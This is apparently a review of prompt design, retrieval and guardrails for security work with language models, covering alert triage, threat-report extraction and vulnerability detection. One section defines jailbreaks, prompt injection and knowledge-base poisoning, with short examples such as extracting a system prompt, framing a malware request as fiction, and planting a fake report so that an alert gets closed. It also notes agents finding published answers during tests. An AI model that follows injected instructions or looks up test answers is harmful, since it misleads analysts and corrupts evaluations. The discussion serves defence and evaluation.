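# Prompt engineering, retrieval-augmented generation and guardrails for security applications of large language models

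## Security tasks and the three measures applied to language models

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of writing and code to continue a text one fragment at a time. Security teams use them to find flaws in software, sort alerts, read reports about attackers, analyse malware and respond to intrusions. Three measures adapt a general model to this work without retraining it. Prompt design is choosing the wording and structure of the model's instructions. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document store and adds the results to the prompt before the model answers. Guardrails are instructions, classifiers or rules that block or limit what the model reads, writes or does.

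Much of the work belongs to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Its most common decision is triage. Detection software raises an alert about activity that matches a suspicious pattern, and an analyst either closes the alert or escalates it for deeper investigation. Analysts also read cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure. They search it for indicators of compromise, traces such as a domain or file hash that suggest an intrusion, and they label attackers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques. Malware analysis means working out what a hostile program does, either from its code or by running it on an isolated machine. Incident response covers containing, investigating and reporting on an attack. Finding vulnerabilities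 often falls to developers and specialist testers, who read code for errors that an attacker could exploit. They keep track of flaws using two sets of public identifiers, CVE for specific known flaws and CWE for types of flaw.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations and lists 15 uses for language models collected from them. The participants thought writing reports and summarising threat intelligence were both useful and feasible. Most did not want a model making the core decisions in detection and incident analysis. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, while models were improving quickly, so the participants' doubts about the models' technical skill may become outdated sooner than their complaints that the models lack local knowledge.

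### What makes the work hard for a general model

A model's knowledge stops at the end of its training data, but security knowledge changes daily. OpenAI's (2025) documentation for its gpt-oss models includes a sample prompt with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a current date of June 2025. A model in that position has no built-in record of the flaws and attacker infrastructure that appeared during that year.

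Models also lack local knowledge, and a later training cutoff would not supply it. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that analysts weigh: which systems the business depends on, who its users are, what regulators require, and even the political situation. Analysts know much of this but have never written it down.

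Mistakes in either direction can do serious harm. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review, so wrongly closing one can let an attack continue. A mistaken containment order can cut off a critical server or block a legitimate partner. Albanese and colleagues link analyst burnout to repeatedly applying the same runbook (a written procedure) to alerts that are mostly false. They also note that a language model can give different answers to identical inputs, which analysts do not expect from their other tools.

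A security model also has to read text that an attacker chose, because the evidence it examines includes phishing emails, malicious code and the web requests in a server's logs.

### How an application assembles the model's input

The model in a security assistant receives far more text than the analyst's request, which may be a single line. The application starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It then adds the request, any retrieved documents and the results of any tools, such as a log search. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it takes several steps and can call tools, the application appends each tool result to the text so far and runs the model again. By the end of an investigation, most of the text may have come from logs and documents.

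In the joining step that OpenAI's documentation describes, each message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one whose role comes earlier in this list. The developer message is usually called the system prompt, but OpenAI reserves its system message for information such as dates and built-in tools. Special markers show each message's role and where it begins and ends. Software then converts the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

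The model has learned to follow that order, but nothing outside the model enforces it. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine can take a query and the user's data separately, so it never executes the data as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from all the text before it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the role boundaries inside several models and found that style can override the markers. Text that sounds like a user's command registers internally as one, even when its marker identifies it as tool output.

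The single stream also makes prompt design and retrieval possible. A developer can tell a model about last week's attacks by adding a paragraph to its input, and an attacker who gets a paragraph into the same input can influence the model in the same way.

### One alert, from arrival to recommendation

Suppose a workstation in an accounts department connects at night to a domain that no machine in the organisation has contacted before. A detection rule matches the connection, and the SOC's central log system opens an alert giving the time, machine, user and domain.

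Prompt design is the first measure applied. The application places the alert below a system prompt that states the task, the permitted outcomes and the answer format. The prompt may require the model to cite the records behind any decision to close the alert. It may also include worked examples of earlier alerts (few-shot prompting) or an instruction to write out intermediate reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

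In the retrieval step, the application looks up the domain in threat reports, the workstation in an inventory of the organisation's machines, and both in recent logs. Document searches often rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Suppose the searches show that someone registered the domain four days ago, that no threat report mentions it, and that a script from an email attachment opened the connection. The lack of a report means very little for a domain this new. Models handled missing records badly in tests by Tsegai and colleagues. When searches returned no records, four of the five investigation methods they studied closed at least 88% of the alerts that came from real attacks.

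Guardrails act at several points. Before the model reads the email, a safety classifier (a separate model that judges whether to block a request or answer) can check the text for hidden instructions. During the investigation, permissions can restrict the model to reading logs. In this case the model recommends escalating the alert and disconnecting the workstation from the network. Disconnection would stop someone's work, so a rule requires an analyst to approve that step first. The model's provider may also run its own classifiers. Because much security work is dual use (useful for both attack and defence), these classifiers can block the analyst's request as well as an attacker's.

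*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a prototype that adds asset and threat data to each alert and returns "escalate" or "close" with a reason. It permits only read-only actions and logs every decision. In a test on six invented alerts, four of which were attacks, the model caught all four and a set of fixed rules caught three (a recall of 0.75), a difference of one alert.

The SOCs that Thurner and colleagues spoke to had put little of this into practice. Nearly every participant mentioned RAG, but only one reported using it.

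### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning

In the example, the attacker chose the domain name, wrote the email and controls any page hosted at the domain. All three could end up in the model's input. Researchers distinguish four ways of exploiting that input, and the definitions here largely follow the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025).

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, someone might present a request for malware as fiction.

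In *direct prompt injection*, an application's user gives it instructions that override the developer's. For example, an employee might get a triage assistant to reveal its confidential system prompt.

*Indirect prompt injection* hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a log entry, an email or a web page. The attacker does not interact with the application directly, and the victim is often one of its legitimate users.

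*Knowledge-base poisoning* means planting false or hostile documents where a retrieval system will find them. The documents need not contain instructions. A fake report that assigns the attacker's domain to a well-known software supplier could be enough to get an alert about that domain closed.

A jailbreak is defined by its aim, which is to defeat a safeguard. Direct and indirect injection differ in who supplies the instruction, the user in the first case and a third party in the second. Poisoning is defined by where it occurs, which is the store that retrieval searches.

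The categories overlap, since a planted document can also carry hidden instructions. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore classify each attack by the point where it first enters the retrieval process. They exclude jailbreaks that use only the prompt, because those need no outside documents. Of the 64 attack papers they survey, 42 mainly concern poisoning before retrieval. They add that detecting injected instructions helps once a document has reached the model but does not keep false documents out of the store.

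Research papers are a poor guide to what attackers do, and the record of incidents is limited. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, as it had in earlier editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted that few recorded incidents involve it. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed to the list, alongside research on thousands of AI security incidents, so the ranking probably reflects a good deal of expert judgement about what could happen.

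### Measuring detection and attack success

Most detection tools give a yes-or-no verdict, and a few ratios describe how often it is right. For example, a codebase might have 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. A tool that flags 80% of the vulnerable functions and 5% of the rest would raise 80 correct flags and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), or 575 in all.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
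|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 80 / 575 = 14% |
| Recall | Share of vulnerable functions that the tool flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.24 |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound functions that the tool flags | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| False-negative rate | Share of vulnerable functions that the tool misses | 20 / 100 = 20% |

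A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, yet 86% of the flags are wrong, because sound functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 99 to 1. If *p* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same tool's precision rises to 94% on a test set in which half the code is vulnerable. A precision or F1 score from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how the tool will perform on real code.

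Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead even more. Tsegai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, 1,247 alerts to investigate by searching logs. An attack produced 225 of the alerts, and routine activity produced the other 1,022. The best of the five standard methods had an F1 of 0.744 and missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. We can calculate from those figures that it escalated 135 alerts, 134 of them correctly, and closed 91 attack alerts. Its accuracy was still about 93%, compared with the 82% it would have scored by closing every alert unread.

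The same team then built AIDA, a system in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each decision. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts but raised about 12 false alarms to the best standard method's one. That is a large improvement, though all but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning in one recorded scenario. Attacks also made up 18% of the alerts, far more than in a real SOC. If one alert in a thousand were an attack, AIDA's error rates would give a precision of around 8%.

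Small test sets also make accuracy figures harder to interpret. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the later model GPT-5 triaged two sets of alerts with 98% and 97.1% accuracy. The 97.1% comes from 35 alerts, five of them attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of the five. The task was also easier in one respect, because GPT-5 received the relevant network recording, while GPT-4.1 had to decide what to search for.

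Tests of attacks on models instead measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a particular attack achieves its stated goal against a particular model. Ye and colleagues report a 60% success rate for a new attack on frontier models that almost always resisted older attacks. They also cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they face, had success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A low rate against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will hold against someone who has studied it.

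## Prompt design for finding software vulnerabilities

The simplest way to search for vulnerabilities with a language model is to paste in code and ask whether it is vulnerable. Researchers have also tested many elaborate alternatives, and these experiments provide most of the controlled evidence on prompt wording in security. In nearly all of them, the model reads a single function or file and gives a single verdict, without searching the rest of the program or running it.

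Early work, in 2023 and 2024, mostly established that models are sensitive to the form of the question. *PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt's format changed accuracy by as much as 76%. It also points out that earlier studies usually varied the prompt together with the model, the data or the scoring, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference. Better-controlled studies followed in 2025 and 2026, although they mostly tested models from before 2025.

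### What each strategy asks of the model

A plain question, or zero-shot prompt, contains only an instruction and the code. These questions vary in difficulty. In *Assessing and Improving Prompting Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a piece of C or C++ code had any exploitable vulnerability. In *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025) gave the model a large hint by naming one type of flaw and asking whether the code contained it.

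Assigning a role means telling the model that it is, for example, an expert in software security. This can only change which patterns from training the model draws on, because it adds no information about the code.

A model can copy the form of its answer from the examples in a few-shot prompt, and may also learn from them how to tell vulnerable code from safe code. Camarato's team used a prompt that shows the same function twice, first without a length check (vulnerable) and then with one (safe). Nong's team supplied ten vulnerable examples, two for each of five types of flaw, and ten safe ones.

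In chain-of-thought prompting, reasoning can affect the verdict only if the model writes it first, because it then becomes part of the input for the verdict. Adaptive chain-of-thought lets the model decide how much reasoning the code needs. Self-consistency runs one prompt several times and takes the majority verdict.

A generic chain-of-thought prompt often leads the model to summarize the code line by line. For vulnerability-semantics-guided prompting (VSP), Nong and colleagues instead wrote examples that follow data flow (where a value comes from and where it goes) and control flow (which conditions decide whether a statement runs). Each example starts from the function's inputs and follows the statements that depend on them until it reaches a sensitive one, such as a write to memory. It then works backwards to find what else that statement relies on, such as the size of a buffer. A model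 prompted this way only imitates the procedure that conventional analysis tools use to compute these dependencies from the code, and it can make mistakes.

A prompt can also ask the model to check its answer. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's "Think & Verify" prompt, the model reaches a first conclusion, then checks its reasoning and adds a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a severity rating.

### One function under three prompts

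Nong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that copies data from a device into memory. This is a shortened version:

```c
static void esp_do_dma(ESPState *s) {
    uint32_t len = s->dma_left;
    if (s->do_cmd)
        s->dma_memory_read(s->dma_opaque, &s->cmdbuf[s->cmdlen], len);
}
```

The last statement copies `len` bytes into the buffer `cmdbuf`, starting at position `cmdlen`, but the function never checks that they fit. If `len` is larger than the space left, the copy overwrites memory beyond the buffer, causing a heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122). The team gave the function to GPT-3.5, a model from 2023.

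| Prompt | What GPT-3.5 wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | It could not judge without knowing how the program validates its inputs | None |
| Generic chain-of-thought | A description of each line, then a remark that important definitions were missing | Not vulnerable |
| VSP | The length comes from the input, the copy uses it, and the buffer may be smaller | Vulnerable |

The third answer is right, but the prompt did not supply the facts that the first two answers lacked. The function shows neither the buffer's size nor any check its caller might make. VSP directed the model to the copy and got it to treat a missing check as a flaw, which would cause a false alarm if the caller had already limited `len`. One success therefore doesn't show whether the prompt made the model more accurate or just more likely to report a flaw.

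### Results when only the prompt changes

Camarato and colleagues built PromptAudit to isolate the effect of the prompt. They took 6,074 code samples in 16 programming languages from 1,000 CVEs in CVEfixes, a public collection of security fixes in open-source projects. Each piece of code appears twice, labelled vulnerable before the fix and safe after it. Five open-weight models, Mistral, Gemma, CodeLlama, Falcon and DeepSeek-Coder, classified every sample with each of five prompts. Anyone can download and run these models, which all have roughly seven billion parameters, a small number by current standards. The data, the sampling settings, the 250-token limit on answers and the software that extracted the verdicts stayed the same throughout.

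That software recorded each answer as safe, vulnerable or unknown. The *abstention rate* is the share of samples without a usable verdict, whether because the model refused, contradicted itself or ignored the required format. *Coverage* is one minus the abstention rate, and

effective F1 = F1 × coverage.

Falcon with chain-of-thought prompting, for example, had an F1 of 0.524 but abstained on 27.5% of samples, so its coverage was 0.725 and its effective F1 only 0.380. The measure penalizes abstention on a vulnerable sample twice, because the missing verdict lowers coverage and also counts as a miss in the recall.

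The table gives averages over the five models. The recall column is calculated from the figures for each model.

| Strategy | Recall | F1 | Abstention | Effective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.41 | 0.401 | 7.8% | 0.361 |
| Few-shot | 0.43 | 0.430 | 11.2% | 0.371 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.46 | 0.465 | 7.3% | 0.427 |
| Adaptive chain-of-thought | 0.21 | 0.287 | 10.7% | 0.254 |
| Self-consistency | 0.37 | 0.420 | 55.2% | 0.197 |

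Camarato and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting performed best on average, but its lead over the plain question comes from one model, Gemma, whose F1 rose from 0.109 to 0.451. Without Gemma, the average is 0.473 for the plain question and 0.468 for chain-of-thought. Few-shot examples had similarly uneven effects, raising DeepSeek-Coder's F1 from 0.308 to 0.507 but lowering CodeLlama's from 0.627 to 0.579. A team that picked its prompt from the averages could easily pick the wrong one for its model.

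More seriously, the verdicts carried almost no information under any prompt. Half the samples were vulnerable, so flagging at random would give a precision of 0.5. Precision lay between 0.487 and 0.531 in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and prompt. Gemma's F1 rose under chain-of-thought because it flagged more samples of both kinds. It flagged 6% of the vulnerable samples and 5% of the fixed ones under the plain question, and 42% and 44% under chain-of-thought. Camarato and colleagues aptly compare this to moving a decision threshold, since the prompt changed how often the model flagged code but barely changed its ability to tell vulnerable code from fixed code.

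That kind of change can raise F1. A program that called every sample vulnerable would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than any result in the study. CodeLlama with the plain question came closest in the main runs, reaching 0.627 by flagging 88% of all samples. Such a tool would be useless on a real codebase, where sound functions vastly outnumber vulnerable ones.

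The poor results may be partly due to the test data. CVEfixes labels code as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, although the flaw may depend on code elsewhere and the fix may include unrelated edits. Nong and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues, who found that up to 75% of the labels in older datasets of this kind were wrong. Wrong labels would push any detector's measured precision towards chance, but they would affect all five prompts, so they do not explain why recall varied so much between them.

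The main runs did not test whether writing out reasoning improves the verdict, because the model had to put its verdict on the first line and any explanation below it. The chain-of-thought prompt still differed from the plain one by listing points to consider, such as where untrusted input enters. Camarato and colleagues also tried the reverse order on 1,232 of the samples. Abstention rose from 9.2% to 32.6% and effective F1 fell from 0.347 to 0.248. The 250-token limit may account for part of this, because a long explanation can reach the limit before the model gives a verdict. Chain-of-thought still had the highest average F1 in the reversed runs (0.459, against 0.420 for the plain question).

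Adaptive chain-of-thought, one of the two weakest strategies, used a prompt instructing models to keep their explanation short if the code was obviously safe or obviously vulnerable. Camarato and colleagues suspect that this led models to answer "safe" unless the evidence was strong. CodeLlama's recall fell from 0.685 with standard chain-of-thought to 0.279 with the adaptive version. However, the drop disappeared for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder on the smaller set of 1,232 samples, so it may not be very stable.

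The self-consistency result is harder to believe. The system collected five answers to the adaptive prompt and abstained if neither verdict had a majority. When Gemma answered that prompt once, it gave a readable verdict on every sample, and five readable votes between two verdicts always produce a majority. Yet in the main results, Gemma abstained on 39% of samples under self-consistency. On the smaller set, with the same answer format, average abstention was about 8%. The 55% in the table looks more like a fault in the main run than a property of majority voting.

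### Following data flow, compared with traditional tools

VSP is a more serious attempt to improve the models' reasoning. Nong and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on more than 8,000 samples of C and C++ code. The models had to detect a flaw, name its type and repair it. The study tried seven prompting strategies, which were the plain question, few-shot examples, examples chosen by retrieval, generic chain-of-thought, code completion (for repair only), VSP, and a version of VSP with instructions but no examples. It also covered nine traditional techniques, including the code analysers CodeQL and Cppcheck and several task-specific neural networks.

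With existing prompts, GPT-4o had the best detection F1 on any dataset, 0.545, compared with 0.523 for the best traditional technique. VSP raised GPT-4o's score to 0.627. For identifying the type of flaw, the best micro F1, which pools the counts for all types, was 0.362 for a traditional technique, 0.411 with existing prompts and 0.473 with VSP. For repair, VSP's best result was 83.3% correct patches, which matched the best traditional result.

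Those detection figures come from vulnerabilities that were already public when the models were trained. The team therefore collected 103 vulnerabilities published after October 2023, the latest training cutoff among the ten models, and tested both the vulnerable and the fixed version of each function. On this set, the best detection F1 was 0.471 with existing prompts and 0.487 with VSP. As in PromptAudit, labeling every function vulnerable would have scored 0.667.

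F1 hides a more interesting result in the same data. The published recall and precision figures can be turned back into counts:

| Model and prompt | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 3 of 103 | 2 of 103 | 0.056 |
| GPT-3.5, VSP | 34 of 103 | 23 of 103 | 0.425 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, plain question | 39 of 103 | 38 of 103 | 0.433 |
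| Claude 3 Sonnet, VSP | 33 of 103 | 14 of 103 | 0.440 |

GPT-3.5's F1 rose more than sevenfold, mostly because it flagged more code, both vulnerable and fixed. Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 hardly moved, but its false alarms fell from 38 to 14 while it lost only six correct flags. The prompt therefore improved Claude's ability to tell vulnerable code from fixed code, although Claude was only one of ten models and still missed two thirds of the flaws. This result shows that a prompt can do more than shift a model's threshold for flagging code, and that F1 alone may not reveal the improvement.

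VSP helped more when the model was told that the code had a flaw. On the 103 newer vulnerabilities, the best score for identifying the type of flaw from five options rose from 0.254 to 0.402. GPT-4o's share of correct repairs rose from 20.4% with the best existing prompt to 43.7%, based on the researchers' manual inspection of the patches. The repair prompt also gave the type and line of the flaw. This difference makes sense because following the data helps a model explain a known problem, but deciding whether a problem exists may depend on code it cannot see.

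Most of the prompt's benefit came from its worked examples. When the team replaced them with a short description of the same steps, GPT-4o's F1 on one dataset fell from 0.627 to 0.09. Assigning the model a role had very little effect. Telling GPT-4o that it was a security expert raised its F1 on the newer vulnerabilities from 0.487 to 0.498, and across all the models and datasets the difference was well below the usual threshold for a small effect.

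Nong and colleagues also read the models' explanations. With existing prompts, only 4% to 14% were correct, depending on the task. Even when the answer was right, the reasoning was wrong in 17% to 69% of cases. With VSP, between 50% and 94% of the right answers had correct reasoning. This may be VSP's most useful improvement, because developers who have to act on a finding need the explanation as much as the verdict. The team traced most of the remaining errors to missing context, such as a call to a function that the prompt did not include, and to incomplete tracking of data and control flow.

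### Asking the model to check its own answer

Zibaeirad and Vieira tested the second pass on VulnSage, a dataset of 593 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and Xen. Most samples cover several functions, and more than half span several files. Ten open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters judged the vulnerable and the patched code under four prompts: a yes-or-no question, a six-step chain-of-thought prompt, "Think" (which requires written reasoning in a separate section) and "Think & Verify".

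Think & Verify reduced ambiguous answers to 9.1%, from 20.3% with chain-of-thought. This comparison excludes the plain question, which allowed only yes or no. Answers counted as ambiguous if they expressed uncertainty, included a request for more context or did not follow the instructions. Average accuracy with Think & Verify was 57.9% on vulnerable code and 57.7% on patched code, compared with 44.9% and 54.9% with chain-of-thought.

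Nearly all of that improvement comes from giving definite answers more often, because these accuracy figures count ambiguous answers as errors. When ambiguous answers are excluded, chain-of-thought was right on about 63% of samples, Think & Verify on about 64%, and the "Think" prompt, which has no second pass, on about 65%. Checking its own answer made a model give a definite answer more often, but it did not make those answers noticeably more reliable. If a person reviews every unclear case, an ambiguous answer can be better than a confident guess.

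The gain over the plain question looks larger, at 21 points on vulnerable code, but the baseline is suspect. With the plain question, Qwen2.5-coder 7B correctly identified 0.3% of the vulnerable samples and 49.9% of the patched ones. A model that labels almost everything as not vulnerable should be right about nearly all the patched code. The scoring probably missed many of the model's answers, which would exaggerate the gain from the longer prompts.

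Zibaeirad and Vieira argue that the models reason rather than simply remember, because Think & Verify scored 67.5% on flaws discovered in 2025, after the models' training. That figure covers only the vulnerable versions, and the same prompt scored 51% on the patched versions. The individual scores differ by multiples of five points, which suggests about 20 samples, too few to settle the question.

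### Agents that read whole repositories

All the models in these three studies date from early 2025 or before, and they had access only to the text in the prompt. Current agents can search a repository, open the file that defines a buffer, find every caller of a function and, if they have permission, run the program. In the example above, an agent could look up the size of `cmdbuf` and check whether any caller limits `len`. Many of the earlier failures came from missing information that such an agent can fetch, so the low scores are a poor guide to what current systems can find.

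Prompts for these agents can also ask for evidence that a flaw is real. *Revelio* (2026), a system for finding memory-safety flaws in large codebases, includes a "bare" prompt for comparison. Even this prompt asks the agent to find every such flaw in a project and to produce inputs that make a test program crash, and it supplies a tool for checking those inputs. A fuller version has two phases: the agent first lists suspected flaws, with the location and trigger condition of each, and then tries to confirm them. This resembles Think & Verify, except that the program's behaviour, rather than a second judgement by the model, determines whether a suspicion was right.

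Instructions about method still seem to matter a good deal. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on five deliberately vulnerable applications. Without source code or a methodology, the models found few of the flaws, while agents guided by a methodology found more than half. When the models read source code, they raised many false alarms, and controlling these required a fixed, non-AI confirmation step. The same approach to source code found more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including parts of Kubernetes. A methodology sets out what an agent does over many steps, so the result is little evidence of whether rephrasing a request or assigning a role helps.

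The choice of context can matter more than either. *Antaeus* (2026) looked for logic flaws, which are errors in what a program permits rather than in how it handles memory, in 35 repositories with one known vulnerability each. A baseline that showed the model one function at a time found 9 of the 35. Antaeus, which selects related code from the repository and puts it in the prompt, found about four times as many as an agent that was free to explore the repository by itself. It cost about $27 per vulnerability found, compared with $58 for the agent.

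*Antares* (2026) suggests why vulnerabilities are hard to find in a large repository. Suspicious patterns, such as unsafe calls or missing checks, appear in many harmless places, and the evidence for a real flaw may be spread over several files. Antares-3B, a small model trained for the task, had an F1 of 0.55 for identifying the vulnerable files in the simplest quarter of cases and less than 0.04 in the most complex quarter. GPT-5.5, a far larger model, also failed on some cases where other models found something.

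The software that runs the agent also makes a difference. *VulnGym* (2026) tested three models in three such programs, with read-only commands, on a set of hard cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9.7% in Claude Code and 22.6% in OpenHands, while GLM-5.2 scored higher in Claude Code (12.9%) than in OpenHands (6.5%). These percentages are consistent with 31 cases, which would make the differences four cases and two, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The programs also differ in their tools and how they manage long inputs, as well as in their built-in prompts, so this kind of comparison cannot isolate the effect of prompt wording.

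It is therefore reasonable to expect wording to matter less for a frontier agent than it did for a seven-billion-parameter model, but the 2026 evidence supports this only indirectly. It more strongly supports providing a method and well-chosen context, and confirming findings by running code. The older studies are still a useful guide to testing prompts. A team should try each candidate prompt on the model it will use, with pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, and count false alarms and missing answers as well as detections.

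*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compares five prompts on WordPress plugins, ranging from "Find vuln." to a detailed role with a four-step workflow. In preliminary trials, some agents searched the internet and found published reports of the flaws they were supposed to discover. Tests that compare prompts for agents need to guard against this, because an agent that can look up the answer may do well with any prompt.

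## Prompt design for alerts and threat reports

An agent can often confirm a suspected memory flaw by running the program, but alerts and threat reports rarely allow such a test. Prompts for this work are therefore designed to control how the model investigates and to produce answers that software or an analyst can check against the underlying records.

### What each technique corrects and what it leaves

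If a prompt only asks the model to investigate an alert, the model has to decide what to look up and when to stop. A prompt can instead list the questions that every investigation must answer, such as which program opened the connection and whether other machines contacted the same domain. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that follows a university SOC's own procedure. It checks the reputation of the outside address, finds the internal machine that contacted it, and then identifies the device and its owner. Fixed questions reduce skipped steps, but the model can still answer them wrongly, and an unusual attack may need a question that isn't on the list.

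Questions that the model writes for itself are less dependable. In the alert-triage test by Tsegai and colleagues, one method had GPT-4.1 make a decision, write questions to check it, answer them and reconsider. This corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong. A simpler instruction to review and revise the decision corrected 16 and made 79 wrong, mostly without retrieving any new records.

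An output format, or schema, lists the fields an answer must contain and sometimes the values allowed in them. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave their models a closed list of attack methods, including "supply chain compromise" and "spear-phishing attachment". Schemas reduce missing fields and inconsistent names, and other software can read the result. However, a schema doesn't catch a wrong value in the right format, and a closed list without an "unknown" option forces the model to choose a value even when none fits.

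Requiring the model to give evidence for each claim reduces unsupported statements and shows a reviewer where to look. The verification prompt in *CTI2TTP* (2026) gives the model a described behaviour, the sentences that support it and the definitions of several ATT&CK techniques. It instructs the model to score each technique by how well those sentences support it, not by how likely the technique is in general. The model can still quote a real sentence and misread it.

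Allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer reduces forced guesses, but the model still has to detect when evidence is missing. It can also use the option too often. Banstola and colleagues' assistant labelled 40 of 108 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. In 15 of the 26, the same detection rule had matched a type of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the assistant lacked this information.

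Comparing repeated runs exposes answers that depend on chance, but not errors that most runs share, such as treating an empty search as proof that nothing happened. When Tsegai and colleagues took the majority verdict of three investigations, the system missed 54.2% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for a single-pass prompt, and used more than five times as many tokens. The three investigations also searched differently from the single-pass prompt, so voting may not have caused the worse result.

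AIDA, the multi-agent system from the same team, combines several of these techniques. Each proposed decision must follow a schema and cite entries in an evidence log. A search with no results counts as a gap in the evidence, and closing an alert requires either evidence of a harmless cause or a reasonably complete investigation. One agent, the judge, can request more evidence before deciding, though it never did so with GPT-4.1.

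On a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA scored an F1 of 0.952. A single agent that kept the same evidence log, without a challenger or a judge, scored 0.917 and used less than a fifth as many tokens. The difference in F1 could be due to chance. The best standard method scored only 0.744 on the full set, so most of AIDA's improvement may come from how it gathers and records evidence, and little from having agents challenge each other. The team had tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recorded scenario, which probably helped. On a second scenario, with 20 attack alerts among 337, the full system caught 19 and raised two false alarms.

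### From a paragraph to a structured record

Suppose an application numbers the sentences of this invented threat report before giving it to a model:

> (1) In March 2026, the group emailed finance staff a link to an archive on invoice-portal.example. (2) A script in the archive started PowerShell, which downloaded a second program from 203.0.113.24. (3) That program created a scheduled task so that it would start again every morning. (4) In 2024, the group had broken into similar firms through CVE-2024-0000, a flaw in a remote-access product.

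The prompt requires a list of every indicator, vulnerability and ATT&CK technique. Each entry needs a sentence number and a role of "this incident", "background" or "unclear". The model returns the following record.

| Type | Value | Sentence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | invoice-portal.example | 1 | This incident |
| IP address | 203.0.113.24 | 2 | This incident |
| Technique | T1566.002, Spearphishing Link | 1 | This incident |
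| Technique | T1059.001, PowerShell | 2 | This incident |
| Technique | T1105, Ingress Tool Transfer | 2 | This incident |
| Technique | T1053.005, Scheduled Task | 3 | This incident |
| Vulnerability | CVE-2024-0000 | 4 | This incident |

The last row is wrong, because the group used that flaw in 2024. A SOC that relied on the record might start its investigation at the remote-access product and lose time. Simple software checks would not catch the error, because the row fits the schema and the CVE does appear in sentence 4. A separate check of each row catches it by testing whether the cited sentence, read in its paragraph, describes the March incident. An analyst can answer that question quickly.

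A model can also check whether an extraction is related to the incident, but not every model does so reliably. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had two models check their own extractions in roughly this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 92.5% of incorrect attacker groups mentioned in the reports to be related to the incident, almost the same rate as for correct groups (93.3%). GLM-5.3-Flash did so for 50.1% of the incorrect groups and 87.1% of the correct ones. A team should therefore test the checking model on known background mentions before relying on it.

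Banstola and colleagues saw a similar error on a real ticket. A computer had contacted a public service that reports a visitor's IP address. Some malware also uses this service, and the alert linked to a page about one such sample as documentation. The assistant reported the sample as if it had been found on the computer, even though its draft noted that a search for matching activity there had found none. Requiring a record from the computer itself as evidence would have exposed the mistake.

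### Benchmarks for threat intelligence

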